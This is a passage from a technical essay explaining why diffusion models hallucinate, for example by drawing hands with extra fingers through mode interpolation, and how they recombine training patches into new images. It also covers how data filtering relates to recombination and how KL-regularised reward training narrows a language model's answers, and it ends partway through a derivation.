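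Some of these errors conflict with the scanner's measurements, so software can catch them by simulating the measurements that the restored image would have produced. Other errors are consistent with the measurements, and finding them takes a reference scan or medical knowledge. The first check isn't available for a translator from FLAIR to T1, because there is no exact formula for recovering a FLAIR scan from a T1 scan. CycleGAN's round trip used a learned translation back to FLAIR instead, but this did not prevent the model from adding and removing tumours.

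## A diffusion model that draws hands with extra fingers

A diffusion model needs no discriminator, but it can also draw convincing details that no training image contains, such as a sixth finger on a realistic hand. Its training objective is close to maximum likelihood, which allows some probability between modes. But a network that minimised this objective exactly would only reproduce its training images, so the sixth finger must come from how real networks deviate from that optimum.

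### Noise, denoising and the score

Training begins by adding noise to images. If x_0 is a training image and ε is Gaussian noise of the same size, the noisy image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, often the thousandth, where the image is practically pure noise. A network, ε_θ, receives x_t and t and estimates the noise. Its loss is the squared error

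E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and squared error makes the network average over them. A steering policy that acts on such an average hits the post. A diffusion model only moves a small step towards its average and then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image. As the noise falls, fewer clean images remain compatible with what is left, and the average sharpens. At any step, the current estimate of the final image is

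x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

The estimated noise also gives the score, the gradient of log density used in distillation. The score at x_t is −ε_θ(x_t, t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t), so removing the estimated noise moves x_t towards more probable images.

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards, drawing each x_{t−1} from a Gaussian p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) whose mean depends on the estimated noise. For a training image, one can also compute the exact distribution of the preceding step, q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x_0), which is Gaussian too. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, write out the bound that connects the two. Apart from terms for the two ends of the process, it is

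−log p_θ(x_0) ≤ Σ_t E[ KL( q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x_0) || p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ) ]

If the two Gaussians share a variance σ_t², their KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ_t². The means differ only in that one uses the true noise and the other the estimate. With α_t = ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}, each term is therefore

(1 − α_t)² / (2σ_t² α_t (1 − ᾱ_t)) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Multiplying the usual diffusion loss by a particular weight at each noise level gives an upper bound on the expected negative log-likelihood, which equals forward KL plus a constant. The usual loss drops these weights. Training with it is still mode-covering, but puts relatively less emphasis on the low-noise steps, where fine details form.

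### A perfect network would only copy

On a finite training set, the loss has an exact closed-form minimiser. Its estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy image. As the noise approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the nearest training image, and the sampler reproduces that image.

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works this out for a training set of two numbers, −1 and 1. In this version, the noise has variance t and the data do not shrink. The exact score at x is

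(tanh(x/t) − x) / t

where tanh(x/t) is the weighted average of the two training points. At t = 0.1, this average switches from −0.96 to 0.96 as x goes from −0.2 to 0.2. At t = 0.01, the same switch happens between −0.02 and 0.02. Near the end of sampling it is practically a jump, which sends every sample to −1 or 1.

Neural networks tend to learn a smoother score. When Chen trained small networks on this score with a penalty on large weights, the networks replaced the jump with a straight, gentle slope across most of the gap. Chen also proves that this shape is nearly the smoothest possible for a given small error in the score. Samples that reach the sloping region spread out over the interval from −1 to 1 instead of moving to its ends.

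The share of such samples can be large even when the network fits the score well. Suppose the straight line begins κ standard deviations of the noise away from each training point. Chen's formulas then imply that, at low noise, about Φ(−κ) of the samples end up in the gap. For κ = 2, that is 2.3% of the samples, and the error in the score is about 0.006, on a scale where a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

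Diffusion models also need this smoothing to produce anything new. When Chen placed the two points on a line in a higher-dimensional space, the smoothed sampler still collapsed onto the line and filled in only the stretch between the points. Stopping the exact sampler early only gives noisy copies of the training points. When the training points lay on a circle, networks produced samples along the straight edges between neighbouring points. With eight points, the middle of an edge lies about 8% of the radius inside the circle, and the error shrinks as points are added. Interpolation counts as generalisation if valid data lie between the training examples, and as a fault otherwise.

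### Samples between three bell curves

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) proposes this mechanism as a cause of extra fingers. It calls off-support samples hallucinations, and it uses the term *mode interpolation* for cases where the model produces such a sample between two points that the data support. Others had already reported "mode mixture" in GANs and diffusion models, as *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) points out.

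The simplest experiment used three equally weighted Gaussians with means 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from this mixture and drew 100 million samples from it. The same number of samples from the true distribution would include, on average, about 0.2 samples more than six standard deviations from their means. The model produced samples throughout the gaps between neighbouring modes, with fewer further from the modes.

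Such errors can be very rare. Bhosale and colleagues ran a similar test with means 1, 1.5 and 2 and found about 52 samples per million outside the six-standard-deviation limit. By the opening section's arithmetic, these samples add only about 0.00005 nats to the forward KL, so removing them would barely improve the objective.

Aithal and colleagues compared the learned score with the true one, which they could calculate for a mixture of Gaussians. The true score has sharp jumps between modes at low noise, and the network had smoothed them. When they ran the same sampler with the true score instead, no samples fell between the modes. This shows that the sampling procedure alone does not cause the samples between modes, and that the error lies in the learned score. The true score also differs from the memorising score, because it produces new points from the three bell curves.

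Models interpolated less when they were trained on more data or took more sampling steps. Moving the third mode from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples between it and the second mode than between the first two.

A rough calculation with two training points at −a and a suggests why distance between modes helps a diffusion model. The exact score switches direction over a width of about t/a, where t is the noise variance. If the network cannot represent a switch narrower than w, its score becomes inaccurate once t falls below aw. The midpoint is then √(a/w) standard deviations from either point. With a = 9w, that is 3 standard deviations, and doubling the distance makes it 4.2, which lowers the density at the midpoint roughly a hundredfold. Few samples are still near the midpoint when the network fails. Distance has the opposite effect on a GAN with a continuous generator, because at a fixed steepness,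 more distant modes force more of its samples into the gap.

The distance between modes also determines which ones blend. When the training data was 100,000 points from a square grid of 25 two-dimensional Gaussians, the unwanted samples formed lines between nearest neighbours. Aithal and colleagues then rotated the grid into a diamond, so that modes side by side on the horizontal axis were the grid's diagonal neighbours, which are further apart, and no unwanted samples appeared along that axis.

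### Two squares and six fingers

The next experiment used small black-and-white images with three columns reserved for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared in an image with probability one half, and never more than once. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these images, about 5% of its outputs contained two or more copies of the same shape.

Averaging the pixels of a picture with a square near the top and one with a square near the bottom would give two faint squares, but the model drew two solid ones, so it was not averaging pixels. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. They plotted the activity of its middle layer in two dimensions and found the two-square images between those with a high square and those with a low one. The plotting method, t-SNE, can distort distances, so the plot suggests but doesn't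 establish that the network blended the two kinds of image. The model may instead assemble familiar patches without coordinating them.

Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 photographs from a collection of 190 people's hands against a plain white background. Every hand in the collection has five fingers, but the model produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The photographed hands were large and fully visible, so a common explanation for bad hands in popular image models, that photographs often show hands small or partly hidden, cannot be the only cause. The experiment does not rule out another explanation, that hands are complicated, with many joints and poses.

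It also doesn't establish which modes a six-fingered hand lies between. The image may combine two valid hands whose fingers are in slightly different places, and end up with too many fingers because it keeps both sets of positions. Triaridis and colleagues point to a clearer case, a hand with two thumbs, which combines the back of a left hand with the back of a right one. But they also found hands with five fingers and no thumb, which don't match a blend of any two of the dataset's four orientations.

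### Detecting bad samples from their paths

If a sample is caught between modes, its estimated final image should keep changing late in the process. Aithal and colleagues measure this with the variance of x̂_0 over a window of steps from T_1 to T_2:

Hal(x) = (1 / |T_2 − T_1|) Σ_t (x̂_0^(t) − mean of x̂_0)²

For an ordinary sample from the one-dimensional mixture, the estimate hardly moved in the last 20 steps, while for hallucinated ones it varied widely. Discarding samples with a high variance gave these results:

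| Data | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 Gaussians | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The last row depends on very few images. The paper reports 130 labelled hands, but its counts of 88 good and 40 bad add up to 128. Removing 80% of the bad ones means removing 32 of 40, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 65% to 90%. The best window of steps also differs between datasets. It is the last 15 steps for the three Gaussians and steps 850 to 700 of 1,000 for the shapes.

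A later comparison by Triaridis and colleagues was much less favourable. They generated hands in 25 steps, where Aithal and colleagues had used 500, and discarded the 10% with the highest variance. This removed about 9% of the bad hands, no better than discarding images at random. The detector did work on the grid of Gaussians with a longer sampling process, where discarding 5% of the samples removed up to 71% of the bad ones. A path of 25 steps may contain too little information. The discard rate also matters, since the threshold in the table would discard about 38% of the labelled hands rather than 10%.

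*RODS* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2025) looks for instability in space instead of time. At each step, the method shifts the noisy image slightly and checks how sharply the size of the score changes. In a set of 900 generated hands, it flagged 165 of the 169 that people had marked as bad. However, Tian and colleagues deliberately set the threshold very low, and a high detection rate means little without the number of good hands also flagged. They therefore use the flag to trigger a more cautious sampling step rather than to reject the image. Across their tests, these steps corrected more than a quarter of the bad images detected and did not visibly damage the others.

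Undetected errors can accumulate if generated images end up in later training sets. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on the grid of Gaussians, trained a second model on its samples, and continued for 20 generations. Because the objective was mode-covering, each new model learned to cover the samples that the previous model had produced between modes, and by the end the 25 modes had almost merged into one. Removing high-variance samples before each round slowed the decline more than removing random ones.

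### Making the score steeper

If smoothing causes the errors, more smoothing should produce more of them. Bhosale and colleagues tested this by penalising large network weights more strongly and, separately, by training on less data. Both changes made the learned score smoother and increased the number of samples between the three Gaussians. On hands, however, the error in the score explained only 44% of the variation in the rate of bad images.

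They also prove a lower bound on the model's density at a point outside the data, at a distance δ from a region of high density:

p_θ(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

C is the lowest density on the edge of that region, S limits the size of the score, and L limits how fast the score can change. As we move outwards from the edge, the log density can initially fall at a rate of at most S, and that rate can grow by at most L per unit of distance. The density therefore cannot fall quickly if the score changes slowly. A large L allows a steep drop but does not guarantee one.

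Bhosale and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss for scores that change too slowly. Calculating this for a whole image would take too much computation, so they approximate it from the variance that the network predicts at each step. The rate of bad images fell from 22.4% to 2.3% on pictures of playing cards and from 71% to 56% on chessboards, where software can check whether a position is legal. On hands, it fell from 11.0% to 5.0% in one comparison and from 23.3% to 5.2% in another. The error rate without the penalty was more than twice as high in the second comparison as in the first, so the size of the improvement on hands is uncertain.

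One can also sharpen the score after training. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) does this by subtracting a multiple of the score's second derivative during sampling, which exaggerates the score's bends between modes. Among 100,000 samples, the number between modes fell from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two. On the shapes, images with repeated shapes fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of good images stayed at 92% because blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%.

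Triaridis and colleagues object to sharpening everywhere, because some interpolation is useful. Blending two skin tones gives another realistic hand, while blending two finger positions may not. Their *Dynamic Guidance* uses a classifier to find the most probable class c* for the current noisy image, then adds a push towards that class to the score s:

s(x_t) + λ ∇ log p(c* | x_t)

The class can change from step to step, so the image moves towards whichever mode it is already approaching. This reduced bad images by 74% and 73% on two sets of shapes and by 45% on hands. Guidance towards a class fixed at the start reduced bad hands by only 18%, with large differences between runs. The method adds a mode-seeking element at sampling time, with the usual loss of coverage. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the share of generated images that resembled real ones rose from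 0.53 to 0.77, while coverage of the real images fell from 0.61 to 0.52. Some classes also appeared too often.

### More steps and the number of fingers

Aithal and colleagues' finding that more sampling steps reduce interpolation seems to conflict with a larger study that counted fingers. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 5,050 hands with five fingers each. They used one network to reject images too blurred or deformed to count, and another to count the fingers in the rest. The first three rows below are for a fast sampler that adds no fresh noise, and the last is for the original sampler, which adds noise at each step. The final column shows the share of countable images with the wrong number of fingers.

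| Sampling steps | Wrong count | Too deformed to count | Wrong among countable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.95% | 18.06% | 15.8% |
| 50 | 13.85% | 12.51% | 15.8% |
| 100 | 14.55% | 10.63% | 16.3% |
| 1,000, with added noise | 10.75% | 2.39% | 11.0% |

Fu and colleagues conclude from the second column that more steps make counting errors worse on hands, although they help on simple shapes. But most of the increase disappears in the final column. With more steps, fewer images are too deformed to count, so more of the wrong counts can be detected. Going from 25 to 100 steps therefore seems to have little effect on how often the finger count is wrong. The 1,000-step sampler does better, though it differs in both the number of steps and the added noise. It still draws the wrong number of fingers on about one countable hand in nine.

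These errors are easy to miss in standard evaluations. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the most common image-quality score, closely tracked the share of deformed images but had no consistent relation to the share of wrong counts. Fu and colleagues also trained a model to generate each hand together with its outline. At 25 steps, wrong counts fell from 12.95% to 11.41% and deformed images from 18.06% to 2.94%, yet FID got worse, from 29.9 to 37.7.

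### Does this explain large text-to-image models?

Several generations of image models have drawn hands badly. *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026) finds that generating complex people and hands without defects is still a significant challenge for state-of-the-art text-to-image models. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares the labels in five collections of flawed images, and a hand error is the most common label in each, with a share between 24% and 63%. It suggests that hands are hard to draw because they are small and intricately detailed, which is a simpler explanation than interpolation.

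The decisive control can't be repeated on such a model because nobody knows the true score of the distribution of captioned photographs. It is also unclear which images lie within that distribution's support. A hand around a cup often shows only three or four fingers, so a picture with a finger missing may be close to ordinary training data, while a hand with seven fingers in plain view is much more clearly outside the support. Aithal and colleagues therefore offer mode interpolation only as a potential hypothesis for large models.

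Tests on large models have so far been indirect. Fu and colleagues generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found that changing the sampler and step count had effects similar to those in their small model. This suggests that the two models fail in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the failures lie between modes.

Triaridis and colleagues adapted their guidance method to the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. A prompt such as "a horse in a field" leaves the horse's pose open, and they suspect that the model mixes several poses and draws an impossible set of legs. They added a second model that uses the half-finished image to replace the prompt with a more specific one, such as "a horse lying down in a field". In a study with 18 participants, the share of images marked as hallucinated fell from 52.7% to 45.3%. The drop fits their hypothesis, but most of the errors remained.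 The participants also counted missing objects as hallucinations, and a more specific prompt could have helped for other reasons.

Developers can reduce anatomical errors without knowing what causes them. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) trains a model to prefer correct bodies over versions with defects added artificially, which substantially lowers the rate of anatomical errors on new prompts. This training would penalise extra fingers whether they came from interpolation or from poor handling of detail, so its success does not favour either explanation.

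Interpolation has been demonstrated for mixtures of Gaussians, where using the true score removes it. It is well supported for small image models, where several ways of sharpening the score reduce impossible images, but only plausible for large text-to-image models. A stronger test would vary the smoothness of a large model's score while keeping its data and prompts fixed. If interpolation causes extra fingers, they should become more common as the score becomes smoother, especially in poses that closely resemble other valid poses.

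## A diffusion model that assembles new images from familiar parts

Bradley (2025) reports in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* that a diffusion model trained on photographs from Flickr can draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, although its training set contains no such picture. This is *recombination*, in which the model assembles a new image from parts that all occurred in training. Recombination can be hard to distinguish from mode interpolation. For example, a hand with six well-drawn fingers may be a blend of two valid hands, or the model may have drawn six ordinary fingers without tracking how many there were.

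Recombination, like interpolation, depends on how real networks fall short of the memorising optimum. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace recombination to the small area of the image that a network uses to compute each pixel. Given the training set and the starting noise, their theory can predict individual generated images.

### Why a local network cannot copy

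Kamb and Ganguli study convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Because the filters are small, the network's estimate at a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around that pixel, a property called *locality*. Because the filters are the same everywhere, shifting the input image shifts the output by the same amount, which is called *translation equivariance*. Such a network estimates each pixel without information about the pixel's position in the image.

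To copy a training image, a network has to compare the whole noisy image with every training image and then move all the pixels towards the same one. A local network cannot do this because it updates each pixel using only the surrounding neighbourhood, so distant pixels may move towards patches of different training images. Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of training images, while locality alone would allow parts from different images but only in their original positions. Together, they allow a patch from any training image to appear anywhere in the new image.

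Among all functions with both limits, Kamb and Ganguli derive the one that fits the ideal score with the least squared error. At pixel i of a noisy image x, it is

Σ_p w_p · (√ᾱ_t · p_0 − x_i) / (1 − ᾱ_t)

w_p ∝ exp( −‖x_Ω − √ᾱ_t · p‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t)) )

The sum runs over every training patch p with the same shape as the neighbourhood. Here p_0 is the patch's central pixel, x_Ω is the neighbourhood of pixel i, the weights w_p add up to 1, and ᾱ_t sets the noise level as before. Each patch moves the pixel towards the patch's central value, and the patches that most resemble the noisy neighbourhood get the largest weights. The memorising score has the same form, with whole images in place of patches. Since the loss is the same in both cases, the direction of the divergence cannot explain why one network copies and the other recombines.

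### Two training images and billions of outputs

In the paper's simplest example, the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, and the neighbourhood is 3 by 3 pixels. Write black as −1 and white as +1, and let S be the sum of the nine noisy values around a pixel. The formula then gives the white patch a weight of

1 / (1 + exp(−2√ᾱ_t · S / (1 − ᾱ_t)))

The sum of the nine pixel values determines the colour of the middle pixel. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, a sum of just 1 gives white 94% of the weight. A memorising network would use one sum over the whole image to set every pixel. The local network computes a separate sum for each pixel, so one region can turn white while another turns black.

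Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel ends up equal to the centre of the training patch closest to its neighbourhood. In this example, each pixel must have the majority colour of its own 3-by-3 patch. A white square on black fails this condition because each corner pixel has only four white pixels among its nine, but a dot made by removing the corners from a 4-by-4 square meets it. A 32-by-32 image has room for a grid of 36 of these dots, and each can be present or absent independently, so two training images allow at least 2^36, or about 69 billion, pictures. Kamb and Ganguli call these outputs patch mosaics, and their number grows exponentially with the area of the image.

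Working with patches also makes the learning problem much smaller. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives the same mechanism for diffusion models that produce discrete symbols instead of continuous pixel values. With K possible symbols per position, there are K^(H·W) possible images of height H and width W, but only K^(w²) possible square patches of width w. For black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels and patches of 3 by 3, there are 2^1024 possible images and 512 possible patches, so a modest training set can contain nearly every patch the model needs.

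### Predicting a picture from its noise

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets. They gave the formula and the trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. They had to take the neighbourhood size, which shrinks as sampling proceeds, from the trained networks, but everything else in the formula came from the training images. They also adapted the formula to the blank border that most such networks add around an image, which gives the network some information about the position of pixels near the edge.

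The measure of agreement, r², is 1 for a perfect match. For the best-matching network on each dataset, the paper's abstract gives a median r² of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, 0.94 on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), 0.94 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.96 on CelebA (faces). The detailed results are slightly lower for CIFAR-10 (0.90) and FashionMNIST (0.93). By either set of figures, the formula predicted the pictures far better than the memorising score did.

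Faces were a partial exception. The U-Net's images of faces better matched the version of the theory that assumes locality but not equivariance. The network's later layers can draw on the entire image, including the border, so they can use each pixel's position. Position is useful for faces because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the dataset.

The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves. Late in sampling, the neighbourhood is less than about 5 pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture becomes a trouser leg does not depend on how many legs there already are further away. For these small networks, this explains wrong counts more completely than mode interpolation does, because it predicts which particular images will have them.

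### What attention adds

Most large image models also use *attention*, which lets every part of an image depend on every other part and so violates the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli applied their formula, unchanged, to a public U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10. The formula still explained much of what the network generated, with a median r² of 0.77 across 100 images, compared with 0.48 for the memorising score.

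In the largest group of these images, the network seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object by smoothing the background and sharpening the outline. This suggests that attention coordinates parts that a local network would leave independent. But the comparison did not include the same network trained without attention, so other differences may account for some of the gap. *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, 2025) extends the theory to attention and likewise concludes that it arranges local features consistently across the whole image. Its evidence comes from a dataset built for the purpose.

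Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* attributes it to the images themselves, in which case even a network that could use the whole image would learn to rely on nearby pixels. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the most accurate formula so far combines Kamb and Ganguli's constraints with locality estimated from the data.

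Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. The standard network, with three layers that shrink the image, produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four such layers it mostly copied training images, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the pictures, even though the network's receptive field stayed the same size. They conclude that a network recombines well only when its built-in tendencies suit the data. The differences might be smaller with more training images, but a developer cannot assume that a minor architectural change will leave a model's novel outputs unchanged.

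### From patches to prompts

Kamb and Ganguli's tests used small images and no text prompts. A prompt raises a different question, because "a cat eating sushi" calls for a combination of concepts, each of which covers many patches. Bradley extends the theory to models that receive several conditions c_1, …, c_k, such as the locations of objects. Suppose that condition j controls its own set of pixels M_j, and that no condition affects the remaining pixels B. The distribution of images is then a product:

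p(x | c_1, …, c_k) = p(x_B) · Π_j p(x_{M_j} | c_j)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each pixel appears in only one term. The score at a pixel in M_j therefore depends only on the pixels in M_j and on condition j. Bradley proves that the reverse also holds. A network that learns this structure from pictures with up to three objects has learned every term it needs for a picture with seven.

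Whether a network learns it depends on details that have little to do with the images. Bradley trained models on the same computer-drawn scenes of one to three objects, varying only how the models received the objects' locations. A model given a grid marking every object could draw up to seven. One given a list of the locations could draw no more than three, and one given the location of a single object could draw two. The successful model used only nearby locations to determine what to draw at each point. When Bradley rebuilt the least successful model to work the same way and trained it on the same data and labels, it could draw up to nine objects, which is good evidence that locality was the cause.

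The evidence from large models is weaker. In the image model SDXL, deleting a word from the prompt affected distant parts of the image about equally, and the model rarely put a horse, a dog and a cat in the places requested. Bradley then looked for separation in the network's internal features. Similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 between prompts from the same category, such as two animals, and 0.27 to 0.33 between prompts from different categories. The ratio of same-category to different-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 in the internal features and 1.42 in the pixels, so the features were only slightly better separated. Bradley calls the SDXL results suggestive and leaves open whether local mechanisms explain recombination in large models.

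### Which combinations work

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small models on simple shapes. Every shape, colour and size appeared in training, but some combinations were withheld. The table shows how often the models got the listed property right in the withheld combinations, depending on the share of all combinations seen in training.

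| Combination | Property scored | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

The last row stays low largely because the models drew touching objects, which the measuring software treated as a single object. For the other pairs, the variety of combinations mattered more than the amount of data. When Sethi and colleagues kept the number of images fixed, adding combinations raised accuracy even though each combination had fewer examples. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently raise accuracy. In another experiment, models that had seen each shape in an average of two colours got about 40% of the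 missing pairs right, and those that had seen each shape in six or more got all of them right.

Scenes with several objects are harder. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used grids of 100 pairs and withheld up to 80 of them from training. Accuracy on the missing pairs fell as they withheld more, even with 100,000 training images. Models were best at giving two objects a new pair of colours, worse at drawing a familiar number of objects in a new colour, and worst at placing a coloured object at a given angle from another. Sethi and colleagues found that new combinations of colour and position were easy to generate, but they defined position as a fixed place on the canvas, while Jeong and colleagues defined it relative to a second object. When Jeong and colleagues asked for two kinds of object that had never appeared together,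 the model often drew only one.

In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) studied the order in which models learn to combine parts. They used artificial grammars in which symbols combine into groups, and groups into larger groups, over several levels. If each symbol can expand in m equally likely ways, learning the rules at level ℓ takes a number of examples proportional to m^(ℓ+1). Each further level therefore takes m times as many examples, and the models learned the lowest levels first.

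Favero and colleagues saw a similar order in real data. After training on about a billion words and word fragments, a text diffusion model wrote plausible phrases that did not form sentences. After ten billion, its sentences stayed coherent over longer stretches. An image model learned textures first, then parts of objects, and finally whole scenes. This suggests that testing a model early in training could underestimate the combinations it will eventually produce.

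### Removing the whole and keeping the parts

Developers often try to prevent harmful outputs by removing harmful images from the training data. If they removed every picture of one shape in one colour from a set of four shapes and eight colours, the training data would still include 31 of the 32 combinations, or 97%. Sethi and colleagues' models drew every missing combination correctly after training on 75% of the combinations. A filter that removes only the harmful combination and keeps its parts therefore leaves the model in the conditions where recombination works best.

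The training loss does little to prevent the model from producing the missing whole. Producing it in one output out of a thousand adds only 0.001 nats to the forward KL from the filtered data, by the arithmetic in the opening section. If the model takes prompts, its outputs for a prompt that never occurs in training don't affect the training loss.

Child-safety policy already accounts for this kind of recombination. In April 2024, ten companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to principles for preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Under the principles, as published by the child-safety organisation Thorn (2024), developers should detect such material in their training data, remove it and report it. They should also address the risk of training on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content, because some models can combine concepts they learned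 separately. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to separating the two categories in the training data for its image, video and audio models. This prevents recombination only if no single model learns from both categories, which the wording does not specify. Meta (2024) adopted the shared principles "to be applied as appropriate".

A year later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that several leading companies had filtered their training datasets, though it had not verified the information they provided. It concluded that removing abusive material "isn't enough", because models can still combine what remains, and that more companies need measures against this. It also warned that general filters for adult content can miss abusive material, so removing it requires specialised tools.

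Filtering can still reduce what a model can do, especially when it removes one of the parts. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The models could draw circles of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above, and training on up to eight times as many images from the same range did not help. Jeong and colleagues showed that removing many combinations also works to some extent, though a developer would have to remove many harmless pictures along with the harmful ones. Both studies trained small models on simple scenes, so they do not show how much a filter would achieve on a web-scale dataset, where related concepts are much harder to separate.

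The effect of a gap in the data can also differ from one training run to the next. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models, differing only in their random starting point, on arrows pointing in every direction except those in one quarter of the circle. Four drew the missing directions with an average error below 2 degrees, while three were off by more than 30. A developer who finds that a data filter worked in one model therefore needs to test the next one too.

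*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes steering an already trained model towards combinations it has not seen, using modes recovered from the model's own scores. The results support the idea that what the model has learned already contains these combinations. A model that fails to produce a forbidden combination when prompted directly may still produce it under this kind of steering, so a test of the filter should include both direct prompts and steering.

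## A language model rewarded for answering 1 or 2

Filtering the training data changes what a model learns to imitate, whereas reward training acts directly on the model's outputs. In principle, reward training could therefore discard bad answers and keep every kind of good one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a language model equally for answering "1" and "2". In nearly every run, the model ended up giving only one of them. The textbook explanation is at most part of the answer. It attributes this result to the standard reward objective minimising a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, but the reward also helps to define the target distribution.

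### The distribution that a reward defines

Let q be the model's distribution over answers to one prompt, q_ref the reference model's distribution, and R(y) the reward for answer y. Standard training maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / q_ref(y) ]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the usual penalty, KL(q || q_ref), and β sets its strength. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short derivation of the best q. Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

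J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / (q_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ]

The products in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

p*(y) = q_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q || p*)

Training cannot change β log Z, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which means q equals the target distribution p*. If the model can represent p*, the variety of its outputs after perfect training depends entirely on p*.

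Z cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [ q_ref(a) / q_ref(b) ] · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

The reference model contributes its own ratio, and the reward multiplies that ratio by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap.

### From reward gaps to probability gaps

Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the target makes the higher-reward answer e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, it is only 2.7 times as likely. Reward models trained on human preferences give slightly different scores to almost any two answers, so with a weak penalty the target can concentrate on one answer even when people would hardly notice the difference between them.

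Sampling at a higher temperature does little to undo this. For two one-token answers, a temperature of 2 reduces the ratio of their probabilities to its square root, which still leaves the better one 5 × 10^21 times as likely. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* describes this effect in models trained on human preferences, whose answers stay much the same at every temperature. It adds that the loss of variety is easy to miss because each answer looks good, and the similarity is visible only when many answers are compared.

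If the two rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio at any β. If the reference model answers "1" nine times as often as "2", so does the target. Mathematics and programming tasks often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0. Weakening the penalty on such tasks therefore cannot make an unusual correct solution more common relative to a usual one.

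When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer the target favours. In a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one output a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The reference model thus preferred the worse output by a factor of about 6.7. The two are equally likely in the target when

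β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.132

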